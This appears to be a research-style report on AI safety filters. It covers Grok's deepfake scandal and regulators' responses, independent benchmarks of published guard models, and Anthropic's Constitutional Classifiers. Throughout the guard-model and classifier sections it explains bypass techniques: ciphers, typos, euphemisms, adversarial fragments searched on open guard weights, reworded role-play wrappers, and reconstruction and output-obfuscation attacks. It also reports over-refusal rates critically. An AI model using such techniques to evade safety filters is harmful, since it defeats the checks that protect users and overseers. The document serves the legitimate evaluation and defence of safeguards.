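xAI also told the Canadian regulator that it had extended the protection to all users of its app and website on 14 January. Outside tests contradict this. AI Forensics reported that Grok could still generate sexualised images of individuals on 20 January, and Conger and colleagues found two days later that the restrictions did not extend to the app or website. Those were the routes where AI Forensics and the magazine WIRED had found the most explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. Their private results made the abuse less visible than on X but no more consensual.

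In March, X Corp. said its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The Canadian regulator replied that it didn't know what number had been halved. OpenAI's relative figures for ChatGPT also lack a baseline. xAI gave no measure of success for its app and website.

That month xAI added another paywall, restricting the website's and app's Imagine feature to subscribers. It also limited how much non-subscribers could generate in ordinary chats. Again, these steps changed who could make pictures. xAI also described measures to the regulator that concerned content, including better detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing. It was testing a filter that would consider a request's context. In June the regulator concluded that the companies had still not shown that their safeguards worked. The same week, International Business Times UK's *Grok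 Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) relayed an investigation by WIRED. The continued hosting of old pictures shows that the clean-up was incomplete, though it doesn't prove that the current filter would allow new ones.

The later limits also cover some lawful pictures by design. X's January rule makes no exception for a woman editing her own holiday photograph or for a shop whose model has agreed to wear its swimwear. A filter on requests to "alter" clothing could also stop someone changing the colour of a suit. To find out how often the limits block harmless edits, xAI would need to test such edits alongside harmful ones, much as XSTest does with questions. The quarterly figures the companies have promised the Canadian regulator cover how well they prevent and remove harmful content.

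### Blocks, investigations and penalties

Governments that blocked Grok acted fastest. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three restored access by 1 February, after the companies had announced or promised new safeguards. A national block puts pressure on a company without waiting for an investigation, but it stops harmless use as well as harmful use. When Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks in the third week of January, outsiders were still finding that Grok's app and website could produce sexualised images.

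xAI and X Corp. told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The regulator rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. It found that they had broken privacy law by using people's photographs for sexualised deepfakes without consent, and recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine until they could prove that their safeguards worked. The companies agreed to annual independent audits but refused to suspend the tool, whereas Google had paused Gemini's pictures of people within weeks over much less serious errors. The regulator used the Grok case to call for powers to impose fines and issue binding orders.

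Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) opened on 12 January. Ofcom planned to test X, and Grok within X, in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, without having reached a provisional finding. Grok's standalone app and website are beyond Ofcom's reach because the Online Safety Act does not cover the way they generate images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

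French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk did not attend a hearing in Paris in April. California's attorney general also opened an investigation. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them.

The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms in the European Union to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X or closely related to it, so the law already applied, and questions whether Europe needs new rules when it hasn't enforced the ones it has. AI Forensics reads the law more narrowly and says it does not cover Grok's own app and website,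 in which case even vigorous enforcement would not have affected them.

A new EU ban on AI "nudification" systems, in force since 2 December, applies to both the systems and apps that include them, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. It could therefore cover Grok wherever people use it. But according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, the ban targets sexually explicit images of identifiable people who have not consented, and many of January's pictures showed women in swimwear. AI Forensics had warned that laws limited to explicit images would miss bikini pictures and edits that remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

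## Separate guard models: what independent tests found

xAI built its filters for its own product. A developer that doesn't want to build filters can download a guard model, a classifier that another organisation has trained and published for use around any generative model. Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and OpenAI all publish them. By February 2025 Meta's Llama Guard series accounted for 87% of guard model downloads from the sharing site Hugging Face, as Bassani and Sanchez report in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

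Anyone can test a published guard model without the publisher's help. The results of these independent tests seem to contradict each other. Llama Guard 3 caught 99% of harmful requests in one study and 22% in another.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Most guard models are fairly small language models fine-tuned to label text instead of replying to it. A product that uses a guard sends it the conversation, a list of harm categories and instructions for formatting the verdict. The guard returns "safe" or "unsafe", often with the harm category, and the product's software decides whether to block the exchange. NVIDIA's list has 23 categories, from violence and malware to profanity and unauthorised advice. Many guards can classify either a prompt alone or a prompt together with its answer. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context.

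A guard learns these labels from thousands of prompts and answers that people or other models have labelled. The training data needs both harmful and harmless answers to harmful prompts. As Feng, Zang and colleagues explain in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), builders often get the harmless answers from a safety-trained model, which tends to refuse, and the harmful ones from a model without safety training.

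A guard with a fixed policy is trained on one definition of harm, and changing that definition usually means retraining the guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy that the operator supplies as text with each request, and reasons about it before giving a verdict. The same guard could allow descriptions of massacres on a history site and forbid them in a children's game. Artificial Analysis wrote its own policy of this kind for *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, with an exception for raising a sensitive subject in education, news or fiction. Test results for this kind of guard therefore depend partly on the policy the testers wrote.

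### Scores on public and newly written prompts

Researchers usually test guards on public prompts, which guard developers can also use for training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) checked whether guards score as well on new prompts. Young wrote 145 prompts and tested ten guards on these and on 1,300 public ones. About half of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research work.

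Qwen3Guard 8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it had started much lower. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The guards may instead have learned what a typical benchmark prompt looks like.

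The two sets also differ in their share of harmful prompts, which was 93% in the new set and 62% in the public one, so the new set favours guards that block readily. The two guards with the smallest drops, Granite Guardian 3.2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, got more than a third of the harmless prompts wrong across the whole test. This difference can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because the study's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

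The new prompts may not all deserve blocking. Young's example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking staff into granting access). An IT trainee might ask that, and many operators would want a guard to let it through. The prompts also all come from one author, and with only 145 of them, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. The study is good evidence that high public scores can mislead, but we can't infer much from it about how far a guard's performance drops against real attackers.

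Young also found that two guards sometimes wrote an ordinary reply instead of a verdict. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6% of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Some of these replies contained the harmful material requested. A well-built product would never show a guard's output to the user, but its software still has to handle cases where the guard gives no verdict.

### Harm caught and false alarms

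Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards on 79,331 prompts, 55% of them harmful. They ranked the guards by recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. A guard that blocked everything would rank first by that measure. The false alarm rates below follow from their reported recall and precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

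| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Safe prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | 47% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard came first because the researchers counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have put Qwen3Guard tenth. Even then, it did better than Llama Guard 4 on both measures, and it caught nearly twice as much unsafe content as gpt-oss-safeguard with about the same false alarm rate.

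The false alarm rates are so high partly because of where the safe prompts came from. All of them, and nearly three quarters of the harmful ones, are snippets of web text that an automatic tool had scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted a snippet as unsafe if it scored above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, 91% of the benchmark would count as unsafe, and with 0.7 only 24.5% would. Qwen3Guard's precision falls from 96.5% to 33.8% when the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7, although its verdicts stay the same. Many of its false alarms are probably rude snippets that the tool scored just under the cut-off.

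The same data explain much of gpt-oss-safeguard's poor result. It caught 9% of the profanity and 61% of the material on suicide and self-harm. The profanity figure wouldn't matter to an operator that allows swearing, but 61% is poor for suicide and self-harm, where Qwen3Guard caught 98%.

Artificial Analysis compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA, which publishes some of the guards tested. Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently, and it published every instruction it gave the guards. It used 7,232 prompts from three public sets, including XSTest's harmless questions that contain alarming words and a set of real chatbot prompts of which only about 7% were toxic. It weighted the sets equally so that the largest would not dominate the results. It found the usual trade-off between catching harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones, and concluded that no single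 guard is best for every product.

*Exstill* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models wrongly flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of harmless items, compared with 9.8% for the larger of its authors' own guards. They are promoting that guard, so the comparison needs an independent check. The paper also notes that Qwen3Guard's developers count the "controversial" label as safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gives the better score, but an operator has to choose one reading and keep it.

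### Altered spelling and added text

Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether 15 guards still recognised 100 blatantly harmful requests after small changes: typos, disguised keywords, ciphers and euphemisms. They also made most of these changes to 100 harmless requests, to check whether the guards detected harm in altered requests or merely reacted to odd text.

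| Change to the request | Llama Guard 3 8B: harmful missed | Llama Guard 3 8B: harmless flagged | Granite Guardian 3 8B: harmful missed | Granite Guardian 3 8B: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Typos in keywords | 20% | 0–2% | 2% | 7–27% |
| Disguised keywords | 32% | 0–21% | 2% | 1–92% |
| Euphemisms | 32% | not tested | 7% | not tested |
| One added word fragment | 54% | not tested | 32% | not tested |

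For typos and disguised keywords, the missed-request columns show results for an attacker who picks the most effective variant for each request. The ranges for harmless requests cover the results across all variants.

Typos barely reduced Granite Guardian's detection of harmful requests, but the model also flagged many harmless requests that contained them. It had apparently learned to treat misspelled text as suspicious regardless of meaning. Granite Guardian 3 2B, one of the two smallest Granite models, flagged 40–62% of harmless requests with typos. Few people disguise the keywords in an innocent question, but many type badly or write in a second language.

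Ciphers defeated the guards more thoroughly. For 12 of the 15, at least one of three common ciphers got every harmful request through. A larger model behind the guard may decode text that the guard can't, a weakness Wei and colleagues predicted for simple filters. A check on the model's answer can still catch harmful content if the answer is in plain language.

The "added word fragment" comes from an automated search that uses the guard's own weights to find text that changes its verdict. Publishing those weights therefore lets attackers develop such text on their own copy of the guard. One fragment fooled the guards 44.5% of the time on average, and four fragments fooled every guard on at least 81% of the requests. The attack doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, because the same text must also get past the model's refusal training.

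Another experiment supports Young's suspicion that guards memorise known attacks. Granite Guardian caught nearly every request wrapped in a published role-play attack. But when Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the wrapper and kept its logic, the four Granite models missed between 29% and 98% of the requests. These failures are more informative than the good results, which the researchers warn prove little because 100 blatant requests are an easy test.

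### The filter and the model together

Most earlier jailbreak studies attacked models without filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, used the same filter to check both the prompt and the model's answer. An attack succeeds only if the filter passes the prompt, the model gives a harmful answer and the filter passes that answer. They ran ten published attacks on seven models and tried six filters.

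Most of the attacks did much worse. One automated search got Mistral 7B, a small open model, to give harmful answers to 98% of requests, but only 8% of its attempts got past Llama Guard's checks of both the prompt and the answer. Checking the answer matters most when the prompt is disguised. When attackers hid requests to GPT-4o in computer code, Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers, and 13% of the attempts passed both checks. If the two checks had failed independently, about 9% would have passed.

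Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. That seems right for the attacks they tested, but those attacks were mostly designed to fool a model rather than the filter around it. Bassani and Sanchez's search for added text shows how much better an attacker can do by targeting the guard.

The researchers also gave each filter 417 harmful requests without any jailbreak and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 77% and wrongly flagged 5%. Meta's Prompt Guard, which had stopped almost every attack, flagged all 417 harmless requests, so its success against the attacks doesn't show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The wrongly flagged requests include ones for a poem about the Holocaust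 and a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. Another asks how to access a cash machine remotely, though whether that request is harmless is debatable.

### Refusals the model would have given anyway

When a system with a guard refuses an attack, either the guard or the model may have stopped it. Suppose a model receives 100 attacks, first alone and then behind a guard.

| | Model alone | Model behind a guard |
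|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the guard | – | 50 |
| Refused by the model | 60 | 15 |
| Answered | 40 | 35 |

The guarded system refuses 65 attacks, and the guard accounts for 50 of those refusals, or 77%. But the model would have refused 45 of these 50 attacks anyway, so adding the guard prevented only five harmful answers. An evaluator who credits the guard with the 65% refusal rate, or even with all 50 blocked attacks, overstates its effect.

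Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guard's blocks from the model's own refusals in real systems. Testers can easily tell them apart because a guard's block is a fixed message that the model didn't write. They placed WildGuard in front of two open models and sent disguised attacks in runs of 100. In one run, the guard blocked 28 attacks and the model refused another 34, so the guard accounted for 45% of the refusals. Attack success fell from 57% without the guard to 48% with it. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, the guard reduced attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points.

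How much the guard contributes depends heavily on what it can read. When the attackers put the request into a picture, WildGuard, which reads only text, blocked none of the 100 attacks. When the researchers gave it the original, undisguised request, it blocked 98, and attack success fell to 1%. A guard in real use wouldn't be given the original request, but Zhang and colleagues found test software that stores it next to the disguised one, so an evaluator could easily supply the wrong text by accident.

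### Refusal wording mistaken for safety

The way builders produce training data also causes guards to misjudge answers. Feng and colleagues examined WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. A guard trained on this data can do well by treating refusal wording as a sign of safety without checking the rest of the answer. XSTest found the opposite shortcut in chat models, where an alarming word alone could trigger a refusal.

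To test for the shortcut, the researchers added a short refusal phrase to harmful answers without changing the harmful content. For 37.7% of these answers, at least one of three such phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Neutral sentences did so for only 0.7%. The effect also appeared to some degree in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't published their training data. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers, such as explanations and offers of other help, were barely affected.

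Feng and colleagues then found a few internal components in each guard that were responsible for the shortcut, and suppressed them without retraining the guard. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before. The fault could matter more as developers move from bare refusals to safe completions, because those answers often decline one part of a request and help with another. A guard has to judge the help separately from the refusal before it.

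### What a guard adds and what it costs

A guard helps most when the model behind it refuses few harmful requests and the guard can read the attack. Pixtral 12B, one of the open models Zhang and colleagues tested, gave harmful answers to 60% of requests written plainly inside pictures. Adding a text-only guard made practically no difference, while a guard that also reads images cut the figure to 2%. Qwen3-VL 8B already refused most of the same requests. Attacks on it succeeded only 3–6% of the time without a guard, so adding one could prevent little more.

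A guard model must also be trained for the kind of threat it is meant to catch. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of violations in a set of harmful content but only 54% of prompt injections aimed at AI agents. Its false alarm rate was 9–10% in both tests. An attacker may use a prompt injection to make an agent forward a file or make a payment, which ordinary lists of harmful subjects don't include.

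The delay from safety checks varies widely. In Xin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds per sample for both checks, OpenAI's moderation service took 0.455 seconds, and the reasoning model o3, used as a filter, took 7.22 seconds and cost about one cent. (The text of their paper gives the same figures in milliseconds, which can't be right for o3.) Products can often hide the delay of an input check by running it alongside the main model, but this is harder with an output check.

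Wrongly blocking harmless prompts is usually the bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that Llama Guard 3 blocked about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 10% of the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench, while WildGuard blocked 13% and 78%. The false alarm rate also depends on when the guard runs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that carry out physical tasks. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked the input at the perception stage, and on 18.39% when it checked at the planning stage.

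### Why the rankings differ

Llama Guard's results show how much depends on the test.

| Study | Version | Harmful prompts | Caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassani and Sanchez | Llama Guard 3 8B | 100 blatant requests | 99% | 0% |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama Guard | 417 benchmark requests without jailbreaks | 96% | 6% |
| Harsh and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 12B | 43,393 prompts, mostly toxic web text | 33% | 11% |
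| Young | Llama Guard 3 8B | 935 prompts, mostly jailbreaks | 22% | 3% |

The same eight-billion-parameter version comes first and last in this table. Over half of Young's harmful prompts are jailbreaks collected from the internet in 2022 and 2023. Such prompts often tell a chatbot to play a character without rules but don't yet ask for anything harmful, so a guard that checks for violence or fraud will label them safe. When Bassani and Sanchez inserted their blatant requests into 84 jailbreak texts of this kind, Llama Guard 3 missed only 10% on average, but every request got past it in at least one of the texts.

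A guard model's accuracy can depend heavily on the instructions around the prompt. Young gave five guards the same test with seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point, but Google's ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

The guards' ranking also depends on which score is used. In Harsh and colleagues' results, IBM's Granite Guardian comes fifth by recall and second by accuracy, while Qwen3Guard comes first by recall and fifth by accuracy. IBM Research advertises in *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that IBM's guards came first in an earlier benchmark from the Joint Research Centre, averaging 85–86% across 40 datasets.

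Many studies use F1, a single score that combines recall and precision and therefore depends on the share of test prompts that are harmful. In Harsh and colleagues' test, where 55% of prompts were harmful, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.76 with "controversial" counted as unsafe and 0.61 with it counted as safe. If only 7% of the prompts had been harmful, as in the real chatbot traffic that Artificial Analysis used, the same error rates would give the stricter setting the lower score, 0.21 against 0.39. Harmful requests are rarer still in most products, so an operator who chooses a guard by its F1 on a benchmark where about half the prompts are harmful will probably choose one that blocks too much.

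## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: two generations of filter

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, designed its Constitutional Classifiers only to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their scope is narrower than that of guard models, which have to cover many kinds of harm in products that the models' publishers know nothing about. Anthropic published a first generation in early 2025 and a second in January 2026, and paid outsiders to attack both.

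Both generations target universal jailbreaks, techniques that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden requests in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on these in *Constitutional Classifiers* because they most wanted to stop novices. A novice can't tell a correct technical answer from a wrong one, and a weapons project raises many separate questions. A novice therefore needs a technique that gets full, accurate answers to nearly all of them, and gains much less from one that extracts a single answer or a vague one.

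### From a written constitution to training data

The constitution is a list, in ordinary language, of subjects the classifier should block and subjects it should allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, making and deploying the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the checks on their sale. The allowed list is far longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and fireworks, school laboratory work, and very basic information about chemical weapons. It even includes counterfeiting money, because this classifier is only meant to block chemical weapons content, and Claude's refusal training covers other crimes.

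A language model trained for helpfulness but not safety then writes requests on all these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They do this to both harmful and harmless examples so the classifier can't rely on style alone to tell them apart. They also add ordinary questions written by contractors. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

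The allowed list prevents over-refusal, and including examples from it also improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%. This makes sense because Anthropic sets the thresholds by capping the number of false positives. A classifier that confuses fireworks with weapons needs a high threshold to stay under the cap, so it misses more attacks.

### Filtering the question and the answer

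The first generation consisted of two classifiers, both made by fine-tuning Claude models. Anthropic tested two versions of this system, and for the later one it started from a Claude model that had only been pre-trained. This worked better than starting from a finished assistant, probably because the assistant had already learned a broader idea of harm. For example, it might treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, while the constitution permits some of it.

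The input filter reads the whole prompt. It blocks forbidden subjects and any attempt to agree on a code with the model, whatever the code is for. The output filter reads only the answer, so it might not recognise harmful content written in a code set up in the prompt.

The output filter works while Claude is writing, so users don't have to wait for a finished answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. During training, the researchers gradually shifted from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far. This matches how the filter is used, since a lower estimate later can't restart an answer that has been stopped.

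A filter of this kind can also stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues took answers to 10,000 simulated attacks and cut off each flagged answer where the output filter would have intervened. They then had a language model judge the text a user would have seen. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attacks, that text was already harmful.

### The bounty on the prototype

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who find security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part over two months. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all of them. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of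 that range.

A language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a Claude model without safeguards. An answer succeeded if it contained at least half as much of the key information as the unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports.

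One report seemed to succeed completely, but Anthropic traced the result to a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifiers, which is fair when judging how well they work, but a real attacker would still have got the answers.

The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Participants rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, or got the model to write very long answers, which scored higher because of their length. The researchers therefore think many of these answers scored much higher than their usefulness warranted.

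The main problem with the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it would have stopped many attacks without recognising them as attacks. The bounty showed that Anthropic could build a filter that was very hard to get past, but not that the filter was practical to use.

The researchers also used a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each part of the system contributed. A Claude model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input filter reduced it to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many participants had made their questions milder to get past the filters.

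Sharma and colleagues then estimated what their best attacker's results would mean for a long project. They assumed that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. An attacker facing the filters would get a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one 40% of the time. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, compared with 0.95 without filters. Over 50 steps, this makes success about 36,000 times less likely on average, while the researchers' simulation gave a median reduction of 100,000 times. Both figures depend on the assumption that a single failed step ends the project. The researchers acknowledge that someone who gets a bad answer can often ask again.

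### A version that people could use

To make the system practical, Anthropic lengthened the allowed list, added training data, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. The company chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives on harmless prompts, including those in OR-Bench, under fixed limits.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. These prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the new classifiers in place. The small fine-tuned classifiers also outperformed the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it was only instructed to act as a filter. Compute costs rose by 23.7%. The refusal rate in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage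 points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant.

These results are much better than the prototype's, but they come from an easier test. Some attacks were designed to get past classifiers, but the set was fixed, so nobody could adjust them after seeing what this system blocked. This version also covered only chemical weapons. An improved version with the prototype's wider scope refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, more than four times the advertised increase.

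The refusals also mostly affected people interested in chemistry. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry questions from real chatbot users, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

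### The public challenge

Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and invited anyone to attack it. Participants had to pass eight levels, one at a time, by getting a detailed answer to a question about chemical weapons at each level. The 339 people who passed at least the first level together spent an estimated 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats.

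Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The successful techniques included codes, role play and harmless substitutes for sensitive words. (Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its 2026 announcement, places the universal jailbreak in "a bug bounty program", but it came from this public challenge. The bounty on the prototype produced none.)

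Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weakness. But the participants had only a week, and most had no chance of a prize until Anthropic announced one on the third day.

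### What the separate filters missed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses found in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and has the model put them together. This can get past the input filter because no single passage looks dangerous. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer so that it makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt, and the output filter may not flag it. Both attacks exploit the use of separate filters for prompts and answers.

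These disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the hardest part of GPQA, first normally and then under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% right. The first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed most of it.

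This loss is itself a form of protection, especially against a novice who can't spot the wrong answers, but it is hard to rely on. If two similar attacks differ this much, attackers can probably find others with a smaller loss, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. A test that checks only whether an answer looks detailed will also overstate what an attack achieves, because a detailed answer may be wrong.

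### Reading both sides of the conversation

The second generation replaces the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes. The classifier can recognize a code word that may look innocent in the answer alone, because it also reads the prompt that gave the word its meaning. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to detect once the model starts putting the pieces together. The researchers' existing input classifier worked well on the whole exchange, so they didn't need to train a new kind of classifier.

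To compare the old and new designs, Anthropic rebuilt the first-generation system and ran further bounties with eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of the eight. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and attackers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find them. One attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

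The new design cost 50% more to run because it replaced the small output filter with a larger model that had to process every answer.

### Escalating instead of refusing

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. If the first stage costs *C₁* per exchange, the second costs *C₂*, and the first stage passes on a fraction *f* of the traffic, the average cost is:

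*C = C₁ + f × C₂*

In the two-stage system, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. Average compute per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second stage would use if it ran on every exchange.

A small, weak classifier that refused 10% of ordinary requests on its own would drive users away. Its operator would have to raise the threshold, and the classifier would then miss many attacks. In a cascade, a false positive at the first stage only adds a little computation. If the second stage clears the exchange, the user gets the normal answer. The operator can therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag nearly every attack, and leave the second stage to clear the many harmless exchanges that are also flagged.

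The first stage has to be this sensitive because no later stage catches the attacks it misses. If it flags 99% of attacks and the second stage recognises 95% of those, the system stops about 94%. If attackers find a disguise that gets past the first stage half the time, the system can stop at most half of the attacks that use it, however good the second stage is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned earlier, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), that a cascade can look excellent on a fixed set of attacks and still be weak against someone who sets out to fool the first stage.

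The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Only part of that reduction came from the cascade, because the newer second-stage model and its more efficient software accounted for a threefold reduction by themselves.

### A probe on Claude's own activations

The final system has an even cheaper first stage. It uses a linear probe, which reads the activations that Claude produces anyway while writing. At each token *t*, the probe computes a score and turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

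*zₜ = w · aₜ + b*

*pₜ = σ(zₜ)*

Here *w · aₜ* is the weighted sum of the activations at that token, and *b* is a constant. σ converts any score into a number between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 becomes 0.5. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer because using fewer layers made it less accurate.

Such a probe takes very little computation. In an example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

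A probe trained in the simplest way raises too many false alarms, so the researchers changed the training in two ways. First, they averaged the scores over the last 16 tokens:

*z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16*

Suppose an alarming word in a harmless sentence gets a score of 8 while the 15 tokens before it each get −2. The average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, which still counts as harmless. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and shorter or much longer ones let more attacks through. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

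The second change addresses a mismatch between the training labels, which each cover a whole exchange, and the probe's scores, which it has to give at every token. Two conversations might begin with the same paragraph about garden fertiliser before one turns to tomatoes and the other to explosives. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling that paragraph harmful in the first conversation and harmless in the second. The probe would learn to give it about a 50% probability of being harmful, even though the paragraph is harmless.

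The researchers solved this by giving some positions more influence than others over the loss, which is the total penalty that training tries to reduce:

*Loss = Σ vₜ × ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ))*

*vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)*

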